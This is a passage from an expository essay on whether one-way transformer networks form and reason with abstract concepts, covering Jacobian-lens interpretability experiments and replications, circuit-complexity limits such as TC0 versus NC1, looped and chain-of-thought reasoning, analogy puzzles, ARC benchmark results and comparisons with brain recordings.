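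The boundary at 38% could just mean that the lens fails in early layers, which are a long way from the output it is fitted to. To check, the researchers ran an experiment that didn't rely on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries:

mixture = (1 − α) × first country + α × second country

As α went from 0 to 1, activity in the early layers shifted gradually from one country to the other. In layers from about 38% of the model's depth onwards, activity stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. This is evidence that something changes at that depth, though the early layers could still hold concepts that the lens can't detect.

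The J-space is also small. At a typical position in the middle band, about 25 token directions are active, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in the stream. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared in the lens at once.

Other parts of the network seem unusually sensitive to this small fraction. In the middle band, MLP blocks amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and some attention heads specialise in copying them to later positions. To test what these heads do, the researchers added a concept to the model's activity while it read a question, then asked it what it had detected. The model named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they disabled the 1% of heads in that band that did most of this copying. Disabling randomly chosen heads did not cause a similar drop.

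### What the lens misses

The lens has a direction for each token, so it can identify only concepts that a single token expresses. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear. The direction for a word may also match the model's concept only approximately, which might explain some of the failed swaps.

The lens lists words without showing how they fit together, which is a more important limit for the debate about symbols. It would give much the same list, "John", "loves" and "girl", whether John loved the girl or the girl loved John. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that models impose further structure on these concepts, but the lens can't detect it. The experiments show that a model can use concepts as intermediate steps, but they add little to the evidence on variable binding.

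The lens is also built to find information that a model could output as words. The line-length experiment shows that a model can use information without representing it in this form, so a concept's absence from the J-space doesn't mean the model lacks it.

### Replications and rival explanations

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the paper publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space", which the J-space approximates. He doesn't take a position on how closely it resembles the brain's workspace.

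Nanda also repeated some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the multilingual results but not the poetry and arithmetic results. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes by his team or to the model being weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the unspoken concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.

Nanda describes how a model could answer a two-step question without reasoning in two steps. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might get a general "Frenchness" from "champagne" and separately register that the question is about a capital. If "Paris" is roughly the sum of the two, the model can add them without first identifying France. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness.

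He thinks this is unlikely in Claude, where swapping the unspoken concept in the middle layers worked better than swapping the answer there. He suspects that his questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. He sees no other good explanation for the choice between A and B than that the model first represents whether to repeat or switch, then uses that representation to choose a letter.

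Nanda's team also found that when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, the lens often gave Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Steering the model away from the directions for these phrases made it more likely to miss a pun. In one example, it took "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a remark about nutrition. The prompts were few and hand-picked, but the result hints that the J-space can contain an unstated property of the context, in this case that its meaning is unclear.

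Most other checks on open models have only read the model's representations, without changing them. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool, ranks "spiders" first when Qwen answers the question about legs. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the website Hugging Face, reports that "spiders" ranks first in layers 22 to 24 of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. Neither result shows that the model uses the concept, because neither check swapped it for another to see whether the answer changed.

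*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But the main test was whether each lens could predict the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that their Jacobian lens is worse at this through most of the network, as expected of a method that picks up unspoken steps. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the next few tokens, which is a bigger problem because it is supposed to capture later effects. Still, the post didn't test unspoken concepts or swaps, so it doesn't establish whether models this small have a J-space.

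*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) points out that blocking or replacing a message between two parts of a network doesn't show how the receiving part uses it. The receiver might combine the message with its own information or merely pass on an answer that the message already contains. In both cases, blocking the message ruins the answer and replacing it changes the answer.

The researchers separate the possibilities by choosing a replacement for which each predicts a different answer. In one example, the network has to say where a football is. One module stores who is holding the ball, and another stores where everyone is. Jeff has the ball and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first module's message with one from another story, in which Bill has the ball and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignores the message, the network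 will answer "room". If it passes on a finished answer from the first module, the network will answer "kitchen". If it looks up Bill in its own records, the network will answer "hospital".

In a small language model built for this test, 97% of the answers were the "hospital" kind. But He and Wu also trained two networks with the same design on different data, and found that one combined information while the other only passed on answers. Ordinary accuracy, ablation and standard patching gave the same results for both networks. He and Wu name the J-space as the natural next target for their method.

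The swap from "spider" to "ant" doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because the answer is 6 whether the pattern includes a stored number or a later step looks the number up. The difference in depth is indirect evidence for a lookup. A better test might use a story in which spiders have three legs and ants have ten. After the same swap, the model would answer 3 if the swap had no effect, 6 if the pattern included the usual number, and 10 if the model used the new concept to find the answer in the story.

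### Sharing concepts without loops

A transformer has no loops like those that sustain the brain's workspace, but the residual stream carries a concept to later layers and attention carries it to later positions. To answer "6" or "Beijing", Sonnet 4.5 worked out a concept and reasoned with it before writing anything, so it could not have relied on reading back its own words. These results contradict the claim that a network needs feedback to work out an abstract concept and then reason with it.

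The sharing still goes in only one direction, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether depth can do everything that recurrence does in the brain.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) looked for the same kind of workspace in two models that run layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a block of four layers a variable number of times, set to sixteen in this study. They compared these with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. They found a workspace in all three, so a model can have one with or without repeated layers.

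The loops did affect how the models maintained a concept. One riddle was about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In Ouro's first loop, the lens gave only words such as "footwear", but from the second loop onwards it gave "Italy". Ouro recomputed the concept in every loop, so an edit lasted only if the researchers repeated it in all the remaining loops.

In Huginn, a concept could stay readable through all sixteen rounds, which looks more like the brain's sustained activity, but the loop could not hold the concept by itself. Huginn receives the original input again in every round. When Wang and Reid cut off that input halfway through, the answer became hard to read within one round and had almost vanished soon after.

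Huginn also did poorly on two-step questions. It got a version of the boot riddle wrong, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its J-space. Swapping the unspoken concept redirected its answer in only 5 of 90 trials. Huginn has about an eighth as many parameters as the Qwen model and was trained differently, so its loops may not be the cause. But at sixteen rounds it applies 68 layers in total, about as many as Qwen, so its loops and depth were not enough to make it good at this kind of reasoning.

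## How much reasoning fits in one pass, and what repeated passes add

The argument from feedback loops combines two easily confused claims, that a one-way network can't hold an abstraction at all and that it can hold abstractions but can't take many steps with them. Swapping "small" for "hot", or "spider" for "ant", tests only whether a network can hold and use a concept. How many steps fit in a pass is partly a mathematical question, and the defenders of loops have a better case on that one.

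### Laying out a loop as layers

A recurrent network applies the same formula at every step. On three inputs, it computes

h(1) = f(W h(0) + U x(1) + b)

h(2) = f(W h(1) + U x(2) + b)

h(3) = f(W h(2) + U x(3) + b)

No line depends on a later one, so each could be one layer of a feed-forward network, provided that the layer also passes along the inputs that later layers need. A recurrent network run for T steps therefore gives the same results, for every input, as a feed-forward network with T layers that all have the same weights. Researchers call this conversion unrolling. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) note in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer with T layers can also work this way, with each layer carrying out one step.

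So if a recurrent network can reach an abstraction in 50 steps, a feed-forward network with 50 layers can reach it too. But the recurrent network still has two advantages.

A recurrent network needs fewer parameters than a deep feed-forward network with different weights in each layer. If the state has 1,000 numbers, the weight matrix W has a million weights, and the recurrent network uses the same million whether it runs for 10 steps or 10,000. A 100-layer feed-forward network would need 100 million, and each layer would have to learn its step separately. With shared weights, whatever the network learns about one step applies to all of them.

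The loop also lets the number of steps vary with the input. If the input has one more item than the unrolled network has layers, the unrolled network can't process it, but the recurrent network can take another step.

Some trained transformers may already resemble unrolled loops. Dehaene and Naccache mention this idea and cite a 2025 study of vision transformers by Jacobs and colleagues. That study trained substitutes that run a few blocks of layers repeatedly, and the substitutes kept most of the original models' accuracy. This suggests that many layers in the originals do similar work. But a substitute can match a network's results without working the same way, and language models may differ from image models.

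### The limit on a fixed number of layers

Theorists work out what a transformer can't compute in one pass by comparing it to a circuit, a loop-free arrangement of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. It computes "or" when k is 1 and "and" when k equals the number of inputs.

TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits can solve without exceeding a fixed depth, however long the input is. Each input length n has its own circuit, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n².

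*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numbers are limited to roughly log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the text. That is enough to point to any position in the text, since 20 bits can distinguish about a million positions. The proof builds a threshold circuit that computes the same function as the transformer. Attention adds up values from as many as n positions, which a threshold circuit can do at a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed total depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than any practical model uses.

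TC0 includes many abstract judgements. The number of layers needed to compare two items does not depend on how many numbers represent each item, and the same is true of judging whether two pairs show the same relation. The theorem therefore does not rule out representing "same" or a relation between relations.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might still solve a problem outside TC0 at every length that matters in practice.

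### Five shuffled cups

Tracking shuffled objects is a standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe a version with five balls. Here it is with cups:

| Step | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
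| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Cup E ends up in third place. If the first two swaps had happened in the opposite order, it would have ended up in first place, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. Five cups can stand in only 120 orders, so a recurrent network can solve this easily by storing the current order and updating it after each swap.

In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. It takes very little computation to translate any problem in NC1 into a shuffling problem. So if threshold circuits of fixed depth could track five cups through any number of swaps, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

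Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but no one has proved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes finding strong limits on TC0 as a central open problem, and notes that strong limits are lacking even for threshold circuits of depth three. *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) still has to assume that TC0 doesn't contain all of NC1. If the two classes do differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. With four cups or fewer, a fixed number of layers is enough in principle.

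Other tasks have the same structure. Merrill and colleagues show that following a chess game does when each move lists only the starting and final squares, though other notations may make the task easier. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves a similar result for following five or more objects in a video. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) notes a resemblance to phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann". *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses shuffling to study how language models track changing situations in general, because any other problem in NC1 can be converted into tracking five objects.

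Merrill and colleagues also trained small networks on a version of the task with 60 possible rearrangements. For each sequence length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy. A recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tried, but transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences on a related task that fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve, so the TC0 limit can't be the whole explanation. Transformers may be able to solve only some of the problems in TC0, or training may fail to find the solutions.

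The same experiments included state-space models, which carry a running state from one token to the next and so look recurrent. In the simplest kind, the update is

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

There is no nonlinear function f. If the state starts at zero, then after three steps it is

h(3) = A² B x(1) + A B x(2) + B x(3)

A computer can calculate the three terms separately and add them, without working through the steps in order. Merrill and colleagues proved that two widely used designs, S4 and Mamba, can solve only problems in TC0, and in their experiments these models needed more layers for longer sequences. So a loop helps on problems like the cups only if its steps can't be reduced to a shallow calculation. Merrill and colleagues got past the limit by adding a nonlinear function to each update, and also by letting the whole of A depend on the current input.

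### Shortcuts and where they break

A transformer doesn't need one layer per swap. "Swap 1 and 3, then swap 3 and 5" is itself a single rearrangement that works whatever order the cups start in. A network can therefore combine neighbouring swaps in pairs. Eight swaps become four rearrangements, then two, then one, in three rounds. For 1,024 swaps, ten rounds are enough.

Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can use this method for any process with a finite number of states, and that the number of layers needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the sequence length. If each round took two layers, a 96-layer model could in principle handle 2⁴⁸ swaps, or about 280 trillion, which is more than any text contains. A model with fixed depth eventually fails as the sequence gets longer, but the cup example alone doesn't show that it must fail on inputs of realistic length.

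In the paired method, the middle layers represent changes that could apply to any order of the cups. This is arguably more abstract than representing just the current order, as a recurrent network can.

Some processes need even fewer layers. Suppose each press of a switch turns a light on or off. One attention layer can count the presses, and the MLP block after it can determine whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues showed that shortcuts with a fixed number of layers exist for a large family of processes, because each of these processes breaks down into counters and simple memories. Shuffling five objects is not in this family.

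To test whether training finds such solutions, they trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 processes, including shuffling five objects, with sequences of 100 steps. For every process, the best model got more than 99% of the answers right on new sequences, even though the networks had far fewer layers than steps and were trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. But each result was the best of 20 attempts, and training was unstable.

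The solutions were also fragile. In a random sequence of 100 zeros and ones, the number of ones is almost always between 35 and 65. A network that has learned to count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd may never have learned what to do with a count of 80. Liu and colleagues found that the transformers' accuracy did fall when ones were more or less common than in training, with the mistakes concentrated on unusual counts. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, the recurrent network used for comparison, made no mistakes in these tests.

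The recurrent network needs only the rule that each one flips the answer, which works at any length. The transformer seems to rely on the count, which isn't part of the problem. Both get the usual cases right, as Marcus's rules for copying even numbers did, but the recurrent network has the more general concept. The LSTM also did better when training showed the correct intermediate state only occasionally. This is good evidence that loops can help a network learn a general rule, even when a one-way network could represent it.

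Klein bases his account of language models on these shortcuts, but the experiments support it only indirectly, because they used small networks and artificial sequences.

### Chains of facts

Following a cup resembles answering a question that requires several facts, since each answer determines what to look up next. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) makes the resemblance exact by drawing five points for each stage of the shuffle and connecting each point to where that cup goes next. Finding the cup then means following a path. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of fixed depth can do no better than chance at telling whether two points in an arbitrary network are connected. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also turns the shuffling problem into following a path.

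Questions with two steps, or "hops", are far from this limit, but a model can still run out of layers. In 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is". The model has to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. They found that several language models identified the first person in earlier layers and the second in later ones. Sometimes the first hop seemed to finish too late for the remaining layers to complete the second.

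Suppose a 32-layer model retrieves facts about marriages mainly in layers 10 to 20. If it doesn't identify Lennon until layer 22, those layers have already run. Unless later layers hold another copy of the marriage fact, the model can store both facts and still fail to combine them.

Biran and colleagues tested this by taking the activity from a later layer, inserting it at an earlier one and letting the model continue. The model then runs some of its layers a second time, as a loop would allow. In the most favourable setting, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer for more than half of the questions the model had got wrong. This figure overstates what a simple loop would achieve, because the researchers tried many combinations for each question and counted a success if any worked. But the result shows that the order of the layers, rather than missing knowledge, can cause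 failures.

Newer models are less limited. Anthropic's J-space experiments on two-step questions and mental arithmetic suggest that large models can often finish one step early enough for later layers to do the next. The 2024 result therefore reflects a limit of particular models, not a general barrier to two-step reasoning. But longer chains still need more layers or a shortcut, and success on two steps doesn't show how many a model can manage.

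### Writing the steps down

The TC0 limit applies to a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude models that read their own earlier output, as a language model does when it writes a chain of thought.

With the cups, a model can write the current order after every swap. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the latest swap, so a table with 1,200 entries (120 orders times ten possible swaps) covers every case. Each pass does a small, fixed amount of work, and the number of passes grows with the number of swaps.

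The same approach works for any algorithm. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any algorithm by reading and writing symbols on a tape, one at a time. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* notes that a circuit of fixed depth can compute the machine's next state from its current one. A transformer can therefore carry out one step of the algorithm, write down the result, and read it back for the next step. The theorem is that a transformer with suitable weights and enough room to write can carry out any computation that a computer can, and can efficiently solve any problem that has an efficient solution.

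A written token carries at most about 17 bits, which is more than enough for the cups, since specifying one of 120 orders takes fewer than 7. Other intermediate states are harder to put into words. Byrnes's example was a new understanding of matrices, which each pass would have to recover from a written explanation. By the theorem, a suitable way of writing things down exists for any algorithm, but training may not find it, and it may not be short.

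Training can find the step-by-step method in simple cases. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate states and to favour recent positions when reading them back. These transformers learned the method and, like the LSTM, stayed perfectly accurate on unusual counts and longer sequences. Their layers were still one-way, so the improvement came from writing out the steps and using them.

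### Running the layers again

Looped models, which repeat their layers without producing any text in between, are still subject to the formal limit if the number of repetitions is fixed. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, so it is equivalent to a 192-layer network with shared weights, which is deep but still has a fixed depth.

If the number of rounds can grow with the input, the limit no longer applies. Tracking the cups takes only one extra round each time the number of swaps doubles. Each round performs the same operation, combining neighbouring rearrangements, so one set of weights could in principle be used for all of them. A looped model that learned this would need fewer parameters than an ordinary transformer and could handle longer sequences by running more rounds.

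Repeating layers could also help when a fact arrives too late to be used, because the layers that recall the next fact run again in the next round. But looping doesn't guarantee this, as Huginn's failure on the boot riddle showed.

Latent-reasoning models pass vectors between steps instead of written tokens. Attention Latent Feedback, a recent design with feedback between tokens, does something similar as it processes text. In the cups example, such a model could carry the current order from one swap to the next without writing it down. The number of steps could then grow with the length of the text, as in a recurrent network. Attention Latent Feedback improved scores on ordinary benchmarks only slightly, perhaps because few questions need a long chain of steps that the model can't write out.

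A model with feedback between tokens can no longer process a whole training text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this is a general trade-off, and that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They also say the restriction might help networks learn by narrowing the solutions they can find, but that they have no evidence for this.

### Mathematical proofs from many passes

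The most impressive reasoning by language models comes from systems that make a very large number of passes. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that two classes called VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The question dates from the 1970s and concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute formulas.

A small example gives an idea of the problem. For a table of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, there are fast methods for the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. Anthropic's result, as Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, is that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes a circuit of size at least

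2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

The proof doesn't settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ. It is about the limits of circuits that add and multiply numbers, and Fortnow says it doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, lists no human author, and comes with 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. If a language model wrote all that code, at one pass per token, the finished version alone required at least 73,000 passes, and probably many more, since most lines contain several tokens. Any earlier reasoning and failed drafts would add to the total. If the model could run Lean as it worked, the error messages would have given it more feedback.

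Another result from the same week involved a method for connecting all the points in a network with the lowest total edge weight. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes its three human authors, who say that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas. They ran the model at its "Ultra" and "Max" effort settings, which let it reason more before it answers.

These results are strong evidence against Lunt's view that language models are terrible at deep thinking because of their architecture. A proof that settles a question mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 40 years requires new and useful connections between ideas. The results also show that a loop through written text can support very long reasoning, even though each token carries little information.

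Language models that write proofs get feedback at every token, so their proofs are not evidence that a single pass can do the same reasoning. We can't tell from a finished proof whether its central idea took shape within one pass or over thousands, because the text would be the same either way. To measure what one pass can do, researchers have to make the model answer immediately and gradually increase the number of steps the answer requires.

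## How the models' abstractions compare with human ones

Someone who accepts that a feed-forward network can represent "France", "same" or a variable can still deny that it abstracts as people do. They can argue that its abstractions are shallower, depend on its training data and don't apply to new situations. This claim is weaker than the arguments from loops and symbols, and harder to refute because any difference from people seems to support it. But a difference is evidence against feed-forward networks only if one-way wiring causes it.

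### Mitchell's case

Melanie Mitchell, who built Copycat with Hofstadter, has made the best-known case that models lack humanlike concepts. In a 2023 interview with Communications of the ACM, she called a concept "a fundamental unit of understanding." People instantly understand "bridging the gender gap," for example, because they have a rich mental model of what a bridge can be. A network that labels photographs correctly may have no such model. She also said that the essence of abstraction is learning from a few examples, so it makes no sense to train a system on tens of thousands.

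She didn't deny that language models have some ability to abstract. GPT-3 had solved some of her letter puzzles and seemed to have learned the concept of a successor, which surprised her. But she believed that networks would need a way to handle symbol-like entities, and that nobody yet knew how to give them one.

Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a later talk in which Mitchell said that the core of understanding is doing the right thing in a new situation. The columnist, Tom Siegfried, adds that babies learn concepts first and the words for them later, while language models start with words and have to derive any concepts from them.

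That order may matter less than it seems. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) points out that anyone who learns a language also learns a large stock of abstractions that a culture has built up over generations. People don't need language to learn that water is wet, but they rely on it for most of what they know beyond their own experience. The order also results from training rather than architecture, since a recurrent network that learned only from text would get its words first too.

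### One analogy in two alphabets

Hofstadter's letter puzzles are a simple test of whether a system can apply a concept to a new situation. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", because they see the change as replacing the last letter with its successor. The answer "i j k e" fits a more literal rule, "replace the last letter with e".

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 puzzles like this and three other kinds of analogy. On most types of letter puzzle, GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates. They concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. But alphabetical sequences are common on the internet, so GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar strings.

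Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this by shuffling the alphabet. Their version begins:

x y l k w b f z t n j …

The solver can see all 26 letters in their new order while working. The rule stays the same, but the familiar order no longer helps.

| Alphabet | Example | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l | i j k m |
| Shuffled | x y l k → x y l w | b f z t | b f z n |
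| Shuffled, moving two places | x y l k → x y l b | b f z t | b f z j |

In the second row, "w" follows "k" in the new alphabet, so the solver needs the letter that follows "t", which is "n". Someone who reverted to the normal alphabet would answer "b f z u".

*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) used 28 alphabets with two to twenty letters out of place, and two more made of other symbols. Across these and the normal alphabet, people got 75.3% of the puzzles right, GPT-3 got 48.8% and GPT-4 got 45.2%. People did about equally well however many letters had moved, but the models did worse as more letters moved, and worse still with symbols. About 39% of the human mistakes followed some other valid rule, such as the literal one above, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

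A fuller study, Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), found a more complicated pattern. It also used grids of digits with one entry missing. Moving the missing entry away from the bottom-right corner made the models much less accurate, but replacing the digits with symbols made little difference, so unfamiliar material doesn't always lower their accuracy. On harder letter puzzles, people also did badly, and the gap between them and the models was smaller.

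Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet mainly tests counting. A solver has to work out two letters' places in the list to see how they are related. After that, the second puzzle in the table becomes easy: if "1 2 3 4" changes to "1 2 3 5", then "6 7 8 9" changes to "6 7 8 10".

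In the published version of the reply, Webb and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 could say how far apart two letters were only 10.8% of the time. It solved 21.7% of the puzzles by itself, but a version that could write and run code reached about human level, using code to look up the letters' positions. When told not to run code, that version of GPT-4 scored 22.5%.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could often work out the rule once it had the positions. But trouble with counting may not explain every failure. In Lewis and Mitchell's checks, GPT-4 almost always named the next letter of an altered alphabet correctly, and many of their puzzles required only steps of one place.

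One-way processing may also have contributed. A person can look back and forth between the puzzle and the alphabet, but the prompt told GPT-4 to give only its answer. Letting it reason in writing first helped, but less than code did.

The best models now do far better. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 puzzles each, using Webb and colleagues' test.

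| Solver | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in the earlier study | – | 51.5% |

All the puzzles used a single shuffled alphabet that had been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training. Some scores were also very uneven. On puzzles with steps of two places, Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.7% overall but only 3% on those that required replacing a letter that broke the sequence. A model with a general grasp of the new order should have been able to solve those too. Still, GPT-5.4's results refute the claim that language models can't transfer a rule to an unfamiliar alphabet.

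### The ARC tests

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a system can find a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In the 2023 interview, Mitchell said the best program solved only 20% of the puzzles, and she was "pretty convinced" that models like GPT would not be able to solve them very soon.

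They did so within two years. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder described both earlier versions as effectively saturated. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before.

ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%.

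These scores are strong evidence that language models can form a new concept from a little experience. They aren't evidence about what a single forward pass can do, and they suggest that feedback between passes helps. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

The notes resemble the symbol-like entities that Mitchell thought networks would need. GPT-6 Astra recorded positions, lengths and rules in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is or understands much about how the system works.

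### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct answer to a grid puzzle doesn't show which rule produced it, so Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state their rules. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about concepts such as "inside" and "same". When the grids were written as numbers, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures.

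One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead produced a rule that sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. The rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In a slightly different setting, where o3 could run code, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure for people was about 7%, although the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the human rules.

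This is probably the best support for the fallback position, but one-way processing is unlikely to be the cause. These models reason at length in writing, so they had feedback and still chose odd rules. The puzzle format is a more likely explanation, because people never saw the colour numbers that Gemini used. When o3 received pictures and could run code, it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of puzzles but drew the correct grid in only 29.2%, so accuracy alone would understate its grasp of the concepts in that setting.

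Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested how consistently models apply a rule, using 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best open model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Someone who had fully understood a rule would rarely fail to apply it to the next grid. But the researchers didn't test people, who also make careless mistakes.

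The researchers also looked inside Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the examples. In a middle layer, the representations of two puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, were closer together than those of two that required different operations 73.4% of the time (chance is 50%). Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered this only to 71.6%. When puzzles were grouped by the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside", the figure was 64.5%. So the model had an abstraction, though not the one the designers had in mind. Nobody knows whether people's brains would group the puzzles by concept. The researchers also did not test whether the model uses these groupings.

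Two small networks were trained from scratch on the same puzzles. A one-way transformer with ten layers scored 17.6%, and a network that runs two layers repeatedly scored 7.4%. The comparison is rough because the one-way network had more than twice as many parameters, so it doesn't show that repeating layers doesn't help. With 24 examples of each rule instead of three, the one-way network scored 77.4%. Much of its weakness therefore came from having too little training data, although Mitchell could fairly reply that people manage with three examples.

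### Comparing models with brain recordings

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of models and people. Twenty-five people saw rows of eight icons that followed patterns such as ABBACDDC, with the last icon missing, and chose the missing icon from four options. These problems resemble the ABA problems that Llama3-70B solves with variable-like attention heads. Eight open models received the same problems in words. People got 82.7% right, and the three largest models got between 75% and 82%.

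The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) while people looked at the icons. They measured how much the brain's responses differed for each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight patterns, did the same for a middle layer of each model, and correlated the two lists. They used these differences because voltages cannot be compared directly with a model's vectors. A high correlation means that patterns that produce similar activity in the model also tend to produce similar activity in the brain.

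For electrodes at the front of the head, the average correlation across the models was 0.609, based on the 24 people with complete enough recordings. Of all 40,320 ways of relabelling the patterns, only 1% gave a match at least as good. The correlation was 0.162 just before people pressed a button and 0.024 before the problem appeared.

When the researchers compared the models with one person at a time, the correlation averaged only 0.188. Even the correlation between each person's results and the average of everyone else's was only 0.238. The larger figure describes what the group has in common, after averaging removes much of the noise and individual variation.

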